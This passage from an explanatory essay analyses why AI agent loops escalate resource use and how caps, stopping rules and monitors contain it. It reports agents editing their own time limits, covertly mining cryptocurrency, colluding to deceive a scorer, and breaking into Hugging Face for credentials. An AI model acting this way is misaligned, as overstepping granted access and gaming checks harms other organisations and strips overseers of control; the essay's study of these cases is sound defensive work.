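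This account describes many real AI products well, and it explains why a capable system needn't try to acquire anything. It is less helpful when a loop calls the service again after every failure. Ten one-hour calls use ten hours, and a loop with no limit on calls can use any amount of time, even if each call stays within its own limit. Total resource use can therefore grow without any service seeking resources.

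Drexler's argument also depends on the service being unable to edit its own time limit. If it can, the limit is only a default setting, and a planner inside the service may treat it as one more obstacle to finishing the task.

### Tests that can separate a rule from a planner

The bills can be identical, so an investigator needs to change the situation and see how the loop responds. The table lists the predictions for the test-suite loop.

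| Test | Fixed rule | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Does acquisition precede failure? | Starts with four agents | May start with 40 if it expects a hard repair |
| Does it stop when the tests pass? | Yes, if the code ends the loop | Yes, unless it expects the extra agents to help with later jobs |
| Does it extend to unfamiliar resources? | Ignores a spare server that the code doesn't mention | May use the server if it predicts a benefit |
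| Does it change when the company announces that nobody can add agents after round 5? | Still runs 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 agents in the first five rounds | May add agents early, while it still can |

The timing of the first request is weak evidence on its own. A planner that counts costs may sensibly start with four agents and wait to see whether they succeed. A fixed rule can also act before any failure, for example by setting the team size from the number of files in the project.

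Whether a system stops escalating once the tests pass also doesn't show whether it was planning or following a simple rule. A planner whose only goal is to pass the tests would stop, because it has no use for 40 agents afterwards, and a simple controller with windup keeps escalating after the need has passed.

Unfamiliar resources and announced limits are more informative, since a simple rule can't respond to either. But a language model may react to an announced limit without predicting anything about its own job. Its training text contains many stories of people stocking up before a shortage, and it may just be continuing the pattern. The investigator should also announce an irrelevant limit, such as one on office printing, and check that the model doesn't add agents in response.

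By definition, instrumental acquisition requires the planner to represent the resource as useful, so a more direct test is to change that belief and keep everything else the same. Suppose the investigator tells the orchestrator that the remaining tests need a password that only a manager has, so adding agents cannot help. The fixed rule would still add four agents after each failure, but a planner that was requesting agents only to pass these tests should stop. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so each version of the test needs many trials.

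### When the cause is a mixture

Many replanning loops put a simple rule around a planning model. Suppose a harness starts a new session after every failed test run, and in each session the model rents another server for $20 a round. Nobody returns the old servers, so by the tenth session the servers cost $200 a round. The cost would have stayed at $20 a round if the harness had stopped after one session or the model had reused the first server, so the escalation depends on both. Testing only the whole system would not reveal this, so an investigator should also replace each part separately and see whether the spending still grows.

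Training can also lead an agent to acquire resources without explicitly planning to. If coding agents passed more tests whenever they requested extra machines, reinforcement learning could make requesting them a habit. The agents might then request extra machines at the start of every job, even for a one-line fix that needs none.

Thorstad describes an example from earlier research in which an agent had learned to open chests with keys. When it later found itself among many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent that valued keys only for opening chests would have stopped once it had enough. Collecting far more than a goal requires can therefore be evidence against instrumental reasoning, even though it looks greedier.

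A trained controller can also start using equipment intended for something else. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils that hold hot gas in place inside a fusion reactor. The network kept the gas stable, but partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put mechanical strain on the machine. The researchers removed those coils from its control and retrained it, and it succeeded without them. Rewarding stability during training had been enough to make the network use the extra coils. Nothing in the account suggests that it reasoned about gaining equipment.

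A habit of this kind can pass the timing test, because the model may act on it before any failure. The habit is less likely to extend to a resource unlike any in training, or to stop when the investigator explains that the resource is useless. The boundary between habit and planning isn't sharp, since training can also teach a model to plan.

### Extending a time limit after reaching it

*The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a system that used language models to propose research ideas in machine learning, write and run the experiments, and write papers about the results. Its developers limited each run of its code to two hours. In an account they supplied to Dharna and colleagues, they report that when some experiments took too long, the system edited its code to extend the limit to four hours instead of making the experiments faster.

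The change came after a failure, as expected from a reactive rule. The resource was also a familiar one, since the obstacle itself involved time. Programmers often respond to a timeout by raising the limit, and a model trained on public code has probably seen that fix many times. Still, the model may have predicted that four hours would be enough, which would be very ordinary instrumental reasoning. One edit isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct. The developers could have tested this by telling the system that the experiment would never finish and checking whether it still extended the limit.

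In another run, the system added a command that made its script start itself again. Each copy then started another until the run crashed. In the terms of the earlier section on retries, the amplification factor was at least one. The developers count this behavior among the system's "sneaky ways" to run for longer and improve its chance of success. But endless copies of the same script gave the experiment no obvious benefit, and a programming mistake would explain them at least as well. The crash therefore doesn't show whether the system was trying to run for longer.

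Both cases also show a weakness in the bounded-services view. The system nominally had a fixed budget, but it had access to the code that set the budget.

### Mining with no visible use for the money

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a stranger case from the training of ROME, a model for agents, on Alibaba's cloud. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The researchers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker. They then compared the alert times with their training records and found that the traffic matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and that the agent had started the actions that led to it.

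Nobody had asked the agent to mine, and its tasks didn't require it. The agent diverted processors away from training and raised operating costs. In one instance it also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The researchers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use during reinforcement learning.

The word "instrumental" goes beyond their evidence. An instrumental action serves some further goal, but they don't identify one. They don't say what the agent could have done with the money, or give any reasoning in which the agent planned to use it. Mining also took processors away from the training under way, so it is hard to see how it could have earned the agent a reward.

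Other explanations fit at least as well. Public records of hacked servers contain many mining programs, and a model trained on such text might reproduce one when it had fast processors and could run code. Training might have reinforced the action by accident if it occurred in episodes that succeeded for other reasons. Instructions hidden in something the agent read could also have caused it, and would have produced the same match in timing.

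The mining went well beyond the resources the tasks called for, which counts against a simple rule of spending more after a failure. The alerts came and went with no clear pattern over time. But the researchers don't say whether the agent was failing in those episodes, so we can't tell whether failure triggered the mining. A useful experiment would rerun saved versions of the model with easy and impossible tasks, on servers where mining is possible but earns nothing. If the model was mining to make money, it should stop once it learned that there was none to earn, but it would probably continue if mining was just a habit.

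### Planning around a scorer that didn't exist

Agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face left much more evidence of planning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes what three outside researchers found during six days at OpenAI. They had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent.

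OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of secret text as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. They found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents joined the exchange, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

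Failure therefore came before the search for wider access, at least for the agents that started the search. This is some evidence that agents can widen the scope of a job when they haven't met their goal. But it doesn't show whether they were reacting to failure or following a plan, since planners also look for new means when the old ones fail.

The agents' next actions are harder to explain with a fixed rule. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret text without breaking into their targets, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. A loop that simply submitted answers until one passed would have finished there. But the agents had read the paper describing the test and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text. Because of that belief, and not because a check had failed, they spent days trying to deceive or alter a check that OpenAI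 hadn't switched on. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

They also went after resources that had nothing to do with any single task, including login credentials, another organisation's rented computing environment and administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems. METR had AI models label the motives of 100 agents who joined the attack in its busiest hour. The labels overlap:

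| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR had little time to check these labels, so the exact numbers may be wrong. It also found that agents often joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, hoping to find something useful. That fits both the convergence thesis, which predicts that agents will value access before they know what they will use it for, and a trained habit of exploring whatever is within reach.

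Nobody tested the effect of announcing a future limit, but differences in the agents' remaining budgets are a rough substitute. Agents close to the end of their budgets more readily took risks that could ruin their own runs. One agent with little left passed its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget. Another considered a risky experiment but dropped the idea after putting the chance that it would help below 5% and the risk of ruining its run at perhaps more than 20%, a comparison that plays no part in escalation based on a failure count. The pattern across agents is less convincing than that single decision, because the agents organising the experiments deliberately recruited others that were about to run out of budget.

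Some behaviour doesn't fit a simple version of instrumental convergence. Several agents gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this unless it believed its score was already lost, as some did. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations. A habit of helping could therefore have brought many of them into the attack, while explicit planning directed what they did once they joined.

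In the attack, many agents wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these concerns rarely changed what they did. Recognising a limit in words didn't ensure that they kept to it, which also bears on one of Thorstad's arguments. He doubts that advanced systems would pursue a badly specified goal at any cost, because language models understand human values well. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused.

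Thorstad's point about degree still holds, because these agents sought more access than anyone had given them but didn't pursue it by every available means. One agent refused to take part. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, although it continued with the attack. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data.

### What would settle the Hugging Face case?

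The main evidence for planning in the attack is the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives its actions. Dharna and colleagues call it an open question whether such reasoning can be trusted. METR also relied heavily on AI models to read the records and caught those models making mistakes. The agents' detailed work on a check that didn't exist is stronger evidence, because it shows in their actions as well as their words.

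OpenAI could test this explanation by rerunning the same tasks in a sealed environment and telling half the agents that the scorer accepts any correct answer. If those agents submitted the text and stopped, their belief about the scorer caused the search for access. If they kept collecting credentials, a habit or some broader goal would be more likely.

Where the behaviour came from is a separate question, and METR's investigation didn't cover training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behaviour. They could have done so even if the agents were planning, since training may have rewarded this kind of planning.

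### Why the remedy may depend on the cause

The harm is the same whatever the cause. A $200 round costs a company $200 whether a rule or a planner ordered the agents, and processors used for mining aren't available for training. Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in regardless of why the agents did it. Anyone responding to such an incident can contain the damage before working out whether the agents were seeking resources.

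A lasting repair depends on the cause of the escalation. If a fixed rule adds four agents after each failure, an engineer can change one line of code and the spending stops rising. If the cause is a trained habit, developers can retrain the system or take away the option, as the fusion researchers did with the coils. If the cause is a planner, closing one route may not be enough, because the planner may look for another as long as it predicts that more resources would help and gives too little weight to their cost.

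Some remedies could backfire, such as announcing a spending limit before it takes effect. The announcement has no effect on a fixed rule, but it gives a planner a reason to spend before the limit starts. A company that doesn't know which kind of system it has should therefore put the limit in place before announcing it, and keep it in code that the system can't edit.

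## Do hard limits on steps, time and money stop a runaway loop?

A hard cap is a limit on steps, time, tokens or money that software outside the model enforces by halting the run. It works the same way whether spending is rising because of a fixed rule, a trained habit or a planner. If the test-suite loop has a cap of $200, the harness adds up what the agents have spent before each model call and makes no more calls once the total reaches $200.

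Separate token caps can stop one agent while others keep running. *OpenCollab* (Hsu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) traces a run in which three coding agents each had their own token budget. The lead agent asked the other two for repairs but kept working on the problem itself, and its budget ran out after 33 minutes. The other two started only then, and one of them reported its changes to the lead agent, which had already stopped. Both were using tokens for work that nobody could submit.

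### What each limit counts

Step limits are the simplest kind of hard limit. Version 0.6.0 of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has a default limit of 10 turns, according to documentation republished by Tessl. A turn is one reply from the model plus any tool calls it requests.

LangGraph, a toolkit from LangChain, limits the number of supersteps, which are rounds in which several agents can run at once. Ten supersteps with eight agents in each can therefore mean 80 model calls. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* describes the limit as protection against infinite loops. But LangChain notes that complex programs can reach it without any fault, so hitting the limit doesn't prove that a loop has run away.

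Bubble, a platform for building apps without writing code, limits how long a chain of workflows can get. A workflow started by another workflow is one level deeper than its parent, and the default limit is 10 levels. The limit does not stop one workflow from starting 1,000 others, because they all have a depth of 1.

Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar cap that customers can set when they start an agent on the company's platform. There is no default amount. The platform adds up model tokens, web searches and running time at list prices. These items don't include charges from outside services, such as the paid ones the accounting agent called.

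| Limit | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Turns or rounds | Expensive steps and parallel calls |
| Depth | Links in a chain of tasks | Many tasks with the same parent |
| Deadline | Elapsed time | Parallel work, which costs more per minute |
| Tokens | Text that models read and write | Price differences between models, paid tools |
| Money | Usage that the harness can price | Anything it can't price |

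No single limit covers all of these gaps, so a company usually needs at least two. A step limit is an especially poor substitute for a money limit when a growing history makes later steps more expensive.

Some spending also falls outside the cap. Apache Airflow, a program that runs scheduled data jobs, can ask a language model whether to retry a failed task. Airflow's *Retry policies*, which covers versions from 3.3.0 onwards, warns that this call doesn't count towards the failed task's usage limits. The maximum number of retries still applies, so the extra spending can't continue forever.

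### What happens to unfinished work

When a run exceeds its turn limit in OpenAI's toolkit, the program raises an error. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that developers can replace the error with a message, such as a request to narrow the question. The message gives the user an explanation, but the task remains unfinished.

LangGraph also raises an error when it reaches its limit. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, the user nirgi reported losing the agent's partial answer when this happened. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows how a program can avoid this loss by tracking how many steps remain and returning its results before the last one.

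Anthropic's platform pauses the session instead, keeping its history and files. If someone raises or removes the budget, the agent continues where it stopped.

What happens to unfinished work can matter more than whether a run reaches its cap. In one of Hsu and colleagues' experiments, a team of three agents attempted 36 software repairs, with 500,000 tokens for each agent. In 92% of runs, the lead agent used up its tokens before submitting anything, and the other 8% completed. The team still solved 44% of the tasks, because the researchers tested the files as they stood when each run ended. Those percentages correspond to three completed runs and 16 solved tasks, so at least 13 solutions came from runs that the cap had cut off.

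For the test-suite loop, the harness should therefore save the agents' edits when it reaches the cap and run the tests one last time. It needs to set aside money for that run before the loop starts.

Microsoft describes TokenOps, a system that controls the cost of a whole agent run. When spending reaches about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model and instructs it to answer from what it already has. If spending still reaches the cap, the system halts the run and blocks further calls until a person allows them. Ordinary code makes these decisions, so the model can't override the limit.

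Microsoft reports that in 27 trials, average spending fell from $0.068 to $0.014 per run, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. But the system is designed to make runs finish within the cap, and Microsoft doesn't report how many answers were correct. An agent told to answer with the information it has will finish sooner whether or not that information is enough.

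### How far can spending pass the cap?

Suppose a harness has a $50 cap and compares it only with the cost of finished calls. The recorded total is $49.90, and 200 agents each ask to make a call that costs $0.40. All 200 calls pass the check, because none has finished yet, and the final bill is $129.90. In general, the bill can exceed the cap by almost

number of calls in progress × highest cost per call

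which is $80 here. With 20 parallel calls, the excess would be at most $8, so the harness could set its cap at $42 to keep the bill within $50.

A better solution is to reserve, before each call, the most it could cost. Starting with the full $50 and a maximum of $0.40 per call, the harness would allow 125 calls and hold back the other 75. If the 125 calls cost only $0.10 each, it could release the unused $37.50 and start the rest. The drawback is that a harness with $0.30 left would block a call that might cost $0.40, even if the call would have cost only $0.10.

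Hsu and colleagues examined ten other agent frameworks, including LangGraph, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and found none that compared a call's expected cost with the remaining budget before sending it. Their own system does, but the expected cost is only an estimate, so the system checks again after each call and stops any agent that has exceeded its budget.

Spending can exceed Anthropic's session budget by one model request for each thread, or parallel line of work. In Anthropic's example, a session with a 50-cent budget ends at 53 cents. The excess is proportionally much larger when the cap is smaller than the cost of one request. In a test described on LinuxJedi, a software developer's blog, Claude Code ran with a one-cent cap and cost about eight cents after a single turn.

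Runs can overshoot their deadlines for the same reason. Atoti, data-analysis software from ActiveViam, checks the deadline before each tool call and model call but doesn't interrupt a model call in progress. With an OpenAI model, that call can continue for up to 60 seconds past the deadline by default.

Retries in another layer can extend a deadline further. Airflow's 30-second timeout applies separately to each model in a chain of backups, so three models can take 90 seconds. Some providers' software also retries each model twice after a timeout, which raises the total to 270 seconds.

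### Limits that start again from zero

A harness that starts every round in a fresh session can avoid the problems of a long history, but a per-session cap then doesn't limit the loop's total cost. If the test-suite loop runs eight agents a round, each in a session with a $5 cap, a round can cost $40, and the loop can run any number of rounds.

Anthropic documents a similar gap in the Claude Agent SDK, its toolkit for developers. The dollar cap applies only to spending in the current call to the toolkit. If the program resumes an old session, earlier spending doesn't count towards the cap, and clearing the conversation resets the count. On Anthropic's hosted platform, a budget set for a repeated job applies to each session separately, so a $20 budget lets 100 sessions spend $2,000 in total.

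*400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight*, a developer's account of a May 2026 incident, describes an accidental runaway loop. An orchestrator sent a welcome message to a new agent whose network connection kept dropping. Each reconnection triggered another message, which opened a new session that loaded the full instructions. Over about 15 hours, the system made 5,080 model requests and read roughly 400 million tokens, even though each session stayed within its limit.

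The developer reports a message every 60 to 90 seconds, or only 600 to 900 messages in 15 hours. Unless that interval is wrong, each message must have caused several requests. The total may also include ordinary work, since the system used about 100 million tokens on a normal busy day. The bill was only $23 because the developer was using DeepSeek's cheap models. The developer estimates that it would have been $1,245 at Claude Sonnet's prices.

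Stopping the program didn't end the loop either, because the operating system restarted it automatically. The developer had to disable the restart as well. The later fixes removed duplicate messages, merged repeated sessions and added live alerts. None of them capped total spending, so a different fault that opened new sessions could still spend without limit.

Microsoft found a related bug in its own tests, in which a research agent and a summarising agent shared a $2 budget. Each agent counted only its own spending, so together they could spend $4 without either failing a check. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into a shared record that both agents read and update.

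The shared budget suggested earlier for the test-suite loop needs the same kind of record, and it has to cover new sessions as well as new agents. Each agent must check the balance and reserve money in a single step. Otherwise two agents running at the same time could both read a balance of $1 and each spend it.

### Billing alerts and refilled balances

A billing alert usually arrives too late to stop a runaway loop, because it is sent only after the usage is totalled, and someone then has to read it. The accounting agent reportedly spent $50,000 in less than an hour, so an alert delayed by an hour would have arrived after the whole loss. The developer whose agent sent the welcome messages checked a dashboard once a day and discovered the loop only the next morning.

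A monthly cap can stop a runaway loop if it counts spending as it happens and blocks further calls once a team reaches its budget. Microsoft's own comparison lists several products that do this. However, the loop will first use whatever remains of the team's monthly allowance, and the cap will then block everyone else on the team too. Microsoft argues that a monthly cap can't stop a runaway because it acts on a total that is known only afterwards, but this applies only to caps that wait for the bill.

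A prepaid balance is a hard cap only if it can run out. Mint, citing Fortune, reports that Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of a software company, spent $1,000 on one weekend of coding with Claude. His account automatically bought another $1,000 of tokens whenever more were needed. Automatic refills limit the size of each purchase but not the number. A limit of two refills a month would cap the first month's spending at $3,000, including the original $1,000.

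### Can a harness detect repetition earlier?

A loop that repeats itself may waste a lot of money before it reaches its cap. Atoti therefore blocks a tool call after too many identical calls in a row and tells the model why. It also stops running tools after too many failed calls. If the model still requests only blocked calls for several rounds, Atoti ends the run.

These checks catch some patterns and miss others:

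| What the agent does | Identical-call check | Failure counter |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats one failing call | Catches it | Catches it |
| Changes the wording of a failing call each time | Misses it | Catches it |
| Alternates between two successful calls | Misses it | Misses it |
| Makes a new, successful but useless search each time | Misses it | Misses it |

The identical-call check can also stop useful work. ActiveViam assumes that the same call, made twice in a row, returns the same result. That assumption is wrong when an agent repeatedly checks whether a 20-minute test run has finished. The harness should exempt such calls, or wait for the tests itself and call the model only when the results are ready.

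Magentic-One, a team of AI agents that Microsoft released in 2024, relies on a model's judgment instead. After each step, its orchestrator checks whether the team is making progress or repeating itself, and a counter tracks the stalled steps. When the count passes a limit, the orchestrator makes a new plan.

This method can catch useless searches that technically succeed, which neither of Atoti's checks would detect. But it depends on the orchestrator detecting a lack of progress, and an agent that falsely reports a repair could keep the counter low. The method also responds with another plan instead of halting, so a team with an impossible task could stall and replan repeatedly until a separate cap stopped it.

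### A bounded loop can still be unstable

A cap limits what a loop uses, but it doesn't make the loop settle. In the oscillating test-suite example, the number of failing tests alternates between 12 and 4, so a cap of nine rounds leaves 12 failures and a cap of ten leaves 4. The harness can avoid this by keeping the best version so far, but every round after the second is still wasted.

If the swings are growing, running longer can make the result worse. In the earlier example of the house heated using old temperature readings, a cap at round 17 would prevent larger swings but leave the house colder than if the controller had done nothing.

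If a cap resets periodically, a runaway loop can continue in bursts. A limit of $50 an hour still allows $1,200 a day, and the loop can spend all of it if a scheduler restarts every halted run. A loop that regularly reaches its cap needs repair. Lower gain, shorter delays or hysteresis might make it settle, but the cap is still needed because those remedies can fail.

### Choosing a limit from successful runs

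A cap set too low cuts off runs that would have succeeded. Hsu and colleagues gave the same team of agents three different token allowances and told the lead agent the amount each time. They repeated the experiment on a larger set of 72 tasks.

| Allowance per agent | Median tokens per team run (36 tasks) | Solved, 36 tasks | Solved, 72 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 0.88 million | 44.4% | 41.7% |
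| 2 million | 4.17 million | 69.4% | 58.3% |
| 4 million | 5.20 million | 75.0% | 62.5% |

The smallest allowance was about a third of the 1.47 million tokens that a single agent typically used on these tasks, which is probably why most runs hit it. Raising it to 2 million improved results considerably but used nearly five times as many tokens. The further gain at 4 million is small enough to be chance, since rerunning a single agent changed the result on 14% of the 36 tasks. A third of the runs with the largest allowance reached the 90-minute time limit instead of the token limit.

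Telling the agents about the cap also seems to have affected their token use. When each agent had a cap of 2 million tokens but was not told the amount, the median run used 3.05 million tokens and the team solved 75.0% of the 36 tasks. When the agents were told the amount, the median was 4.17 million and the team solved 69.4%. The lead agent used both of its helpers more often when it knew that each had a separate cap. The difference in success could be due to chance, but these results give no sign that announcing the cap reduced token use.

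To set a spending cap, a company can start with what its past successful runs cost. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 jobs would eventually succeed, 95% of them for $8 or less and 99% for $20 or less. An $8 cap would cut off 45 jobs that would have succeeded, compared with nine for a $20 cap.

The higher cap rescues 36 jobs, but it adds $12 to the cost of every hopeless job, or $1,200 in total. The rescued jobs and the nine that still fail add at most another $540. Each rescued job therefore costs up to about $48 extra, far more than the $12 difference between the caps. The higher cap makes sense if a finished job is worth more than that. The lower cap becomes more attractive if a person can cheaply continue from the saved work.

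The right limit also depends on the type of job, and it has to allow for the twofold differences that Bai and colleagues found between runs of the same problem.

Past costs become misleading once a cap is in place, because the records no longer include any successes above it. Suppose the company sets its cap at the 95th percentile of successful runs, then recalculates it every month from the runs that succeeded under the previous cap. Each revision cuts off another 5% of the remaining successes. After the cap has been set ten times, only about 60% of the jobs that could have succeeded would still fit under it, even if the jobs hadn't changed. The company can avoid this by letting a small random share of runs continue to a much higher cap and using those runs to set the ordinary one.

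## How should a loop decide to stop, restart or ask for help?

A hard cap limits the total bill, but it doesn't settle whether the next attempt is worth its price. A simple rule does. The loop should try again only while

chance of success × value of success > cost of the attempt

Money already spent isn't in the rule, because stopping doesn't bring it back.

The loop has to estimate the chance of success from its own failures. Suppose the harness starts with a Beta(1, 4) distribution for p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. This gives each possible p a weight proportional to (1 − p)³, so low values are more likely than high ones and the average is 1/5. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so by Bayes' rule each failure multiplies the weight by another 1 − p. After n failures, the average of p is

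1 / (5 + n)

If success is worth $10 and an attempt costs $0.50, another attempt is worthwhile while 10/(5 + n) is above 0.50, where n is the number of failures so far. The two are equal after 15 failures, when another attempt gains nothing on average. The loop only needs to evaluate the next attempt, because the estimated chance of success falls with every failure, so if the next attempt isn't worth its cost, later ones won't be either.

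| Limit on attempts | Jobs solved | Average cost | Average value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | $1.77 | $3.79 |
| 15 | 79% | $3.32 | $4.57 |
| 50 | 93% | $5.45 | $3.81 |

With no limit, the loop would eventually solve every job, but its average resource use per job would be infinite, because some jobs have a chance of success very close to zero.

The right limit depends on how difficulty varies between tasks, and a high average success rate doesn't always justify more attempts. In the earlier mix, p was 0.5 for 90% of tasks and 0.001 for the rest, so a first attempt succeeded 45% of the time. At the same prices, the loop should give up on a task after only seven failures, because by then the task is 93% likely to be a hard one. If the harness knew that p was 0.2 for every task, a failure wouldn't change the odds of the next attempt, and the loop should keep trying until it succeeded.

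### Why an integral controller does the opposite

An integral controller increases its effort for as long as an error lasts, while under this rule each failure lowers the limit on the resources a loop will use for another attempt. In the heated house, heat reliably raises the temperature, so a lasting error means that the house needs more heat. In a repair loop, nobody knows whether another attempt can work, and each failure is evidence that it can't.

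Failure alone therefore doesn't justify escalation. Suppose the loop doubles its spending after every failure, from $0.50 to $1 to $2, and the extra money doesn't improve its chances. After two failures, the estimated chance of success is 1/7, so a third attempt would cost $2 for an expected gain of $1.43, and the loop should stop after the second failure. A larger team or a stronger model is worth buying only if it raises the chance of success enough to cover the extra cost.

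### Can a monitor spot a failing run early?

A single run can also use a lot of resources, so it would help to abandon a bad one partway through. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of failure in 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents, from four combinations of model and harness. They mainly checked for these signs at 20,000 tokens, when nearly every run was still going. By then, 88% of the agents still running in the largest collection had run a test, and 33% had edited code.

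The researchers paired successful runs with failed ones and measured how often a monitor rated the successful run higher. This share is called the AUC, and random guessing gives 0.5. When both runs came from the same task, the AUC at 20,000 tokens was about 0.50, both for simple counts of the agent's actions and for a small language model trained as a monitor. In the largest collection of runs, it rose to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, but only 23% of the runs were still going by 60,000.

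Other researchers have reported AUCs between 0.85 and 0.94, but mostly by mixing runs from different tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. An agent solved one software task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate, using no information from the run itself, has an AUC of 0.90 across all 20 runs but 0.50 within either task.

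Recognising hard tasks is useful for deciding where to spend money before a run starts, but less useful for deciding whether to abandon one attempt and start another at the same task. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under fixed token budgets, early stopping helped only if the monitor's AUC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, and the early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55. One of their collections of runs was also in Srinivasan and colleagues' study, so the two studies' results aren't fully independent.

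### Choosing tasks and choosing attempts

Srinivasan and colleagues also used recorded runs to simulate a harness that restarts doubtful ones. To restart a run, the harness stopped it at 20,000 tokens and replaced it with another recorded attempt at the same task. The two attempts shared a cap of 75,000 tokens, so the replacement had 55,000. One policy restarted the runs that scored below the median, and another restarted the same share at random.

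| Setting | Solved if every run continues | Solved with restarts by score | Solved with random restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

Restarting by score beat random restarts in two settings, although the scores couldn't separate good attempts from bad ones at the same task. To explain this, the researchers split the difference between the two policies into two parts. Let D be how much more often the first policy stops an attempt than the random one does, and v the change in the chance of success from restarting that attempt. Then

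difference = average of (task's mean D × task's mean v) + average of (D − task's mean D) × (v − task's mean v)

where both averages run over all attempts, and those that finished before 20,000 tokens count as zero. The first part comes from choosing which tasks to restart, and the second from choosing which attempts to restart within a task. The choice of tasks contributed between −0.70 and +1.75 percentage points, while the choice of attempts contributed between −0.11 and +0.24.

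An invented example shows how the first part works. Without restarts, an agent would succeed in nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten at a hard task. Restarting an attempt halves its chance of success because less of the budget remains. If the harness restarts five attempts at each task, the expected number of solutions falls from 10 to 7.5. If it restarts all ten attempts at the hard task instead, the expected number falls only to 9.5. The second policy looks much better than the first, but both do worse than never restarting.

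In the real replay, continuing also used fewer tokens than restarting. Across four caps and seven score thresholds, it did at least as well on both token use and success, and better on one of them, in 216 of 224 comparisons. It tied in seven others. Restarting does worse because, if nobody can tell a good attempt from a bad one, a new attempt is no more likely to succeed than the current one and has to repeat 20,000 tokens of work.

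These results cover open models working mostly on Python software, and replacements that started from scratch. Monitors that read a model's internal state, or check its partial work with tests, may do better.

### When is another attempt worth paying for?

A fresh session clears old mistakes from the context, but it can also discard useful work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a restart that kept some of that work. When the monitor stopped a run, the new attempt received the old code edits but not the old conversation. The agent could inspect, apply or ignore those edits.

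With one model, Qwen3.6-27B, ordinary runs solved 66.6% of the test tasks. Restarting from scratch raised this to 66.8%, and restarting with the old edits raised it to 71.8%. The monitor also stopped some runs that would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch failed to recover 27.5% of these runs, compared with 8.8% when the old edits were available.

Getting the better result took 44% more tokens than ordinary runs, while restarting from scratch took 18% more. Each new attempt also had its own budget, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues made both attempts share one, so the two studies don't conflict. Wang and colleagues tested their method on only 100 tasks in a single harness.

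The stopping rule depends on the chance that the next attempt succeeds, which the saved edits raise. Other changes can raise it too. If the test server was down during ten of the loop's failures, those failures aren't evidence that the repair is hard, and the harness should leave them out of the count. A new method also needs its own estimate of the chance of success. On 7,102 tasks that Srinivasan and colleagues could compare, the same model solved 47.3% in one harness and 33.2% in another.

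Earlier failures are still evidence that a task is hard, however, because tasks that were hard in one harness tended to be hard in the other (rank correlation 0.67). A loop that resets its failure count whenever the model's output describes a new approach may never stop. The harness should therefore lower the count only for a change it can check, such as a repaired server or a test that now passes, and keep the overall cap.

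### Forecasting the rest of the bill

When deciding whether to continue a run, a loop should count only the remaining cost. Suppose a full run costs $2, the current run needs another $0.50 to finish, and either this run or a new one has a 20% chance of a success worth $10. Both have an expected return of $2, but finishing the current run costs $0.50 and starting a new one costs $2. The chance of success is hard to update halfway through a run, but the remaining cost is easier to forecast.

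*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how many more tokens a run will use and revises the estimate after each model call. It counts tokens added to the history again in every later call, so a step that adds g tokens with n calls remaining adds n × g tokens to the rest of the run. For example, a 5,000-token test log adds 100,000 tokens when 20 calls remain. On software repairs by GPT-5.4, where an average of 286,000 tokens remained, the forecasts were wrong by 80,000 on average, compared with 115,000 for the best competing method. Forecasts made before a run started were slightly less accurate than those of the best alternative, averaged across all the models and tasks.

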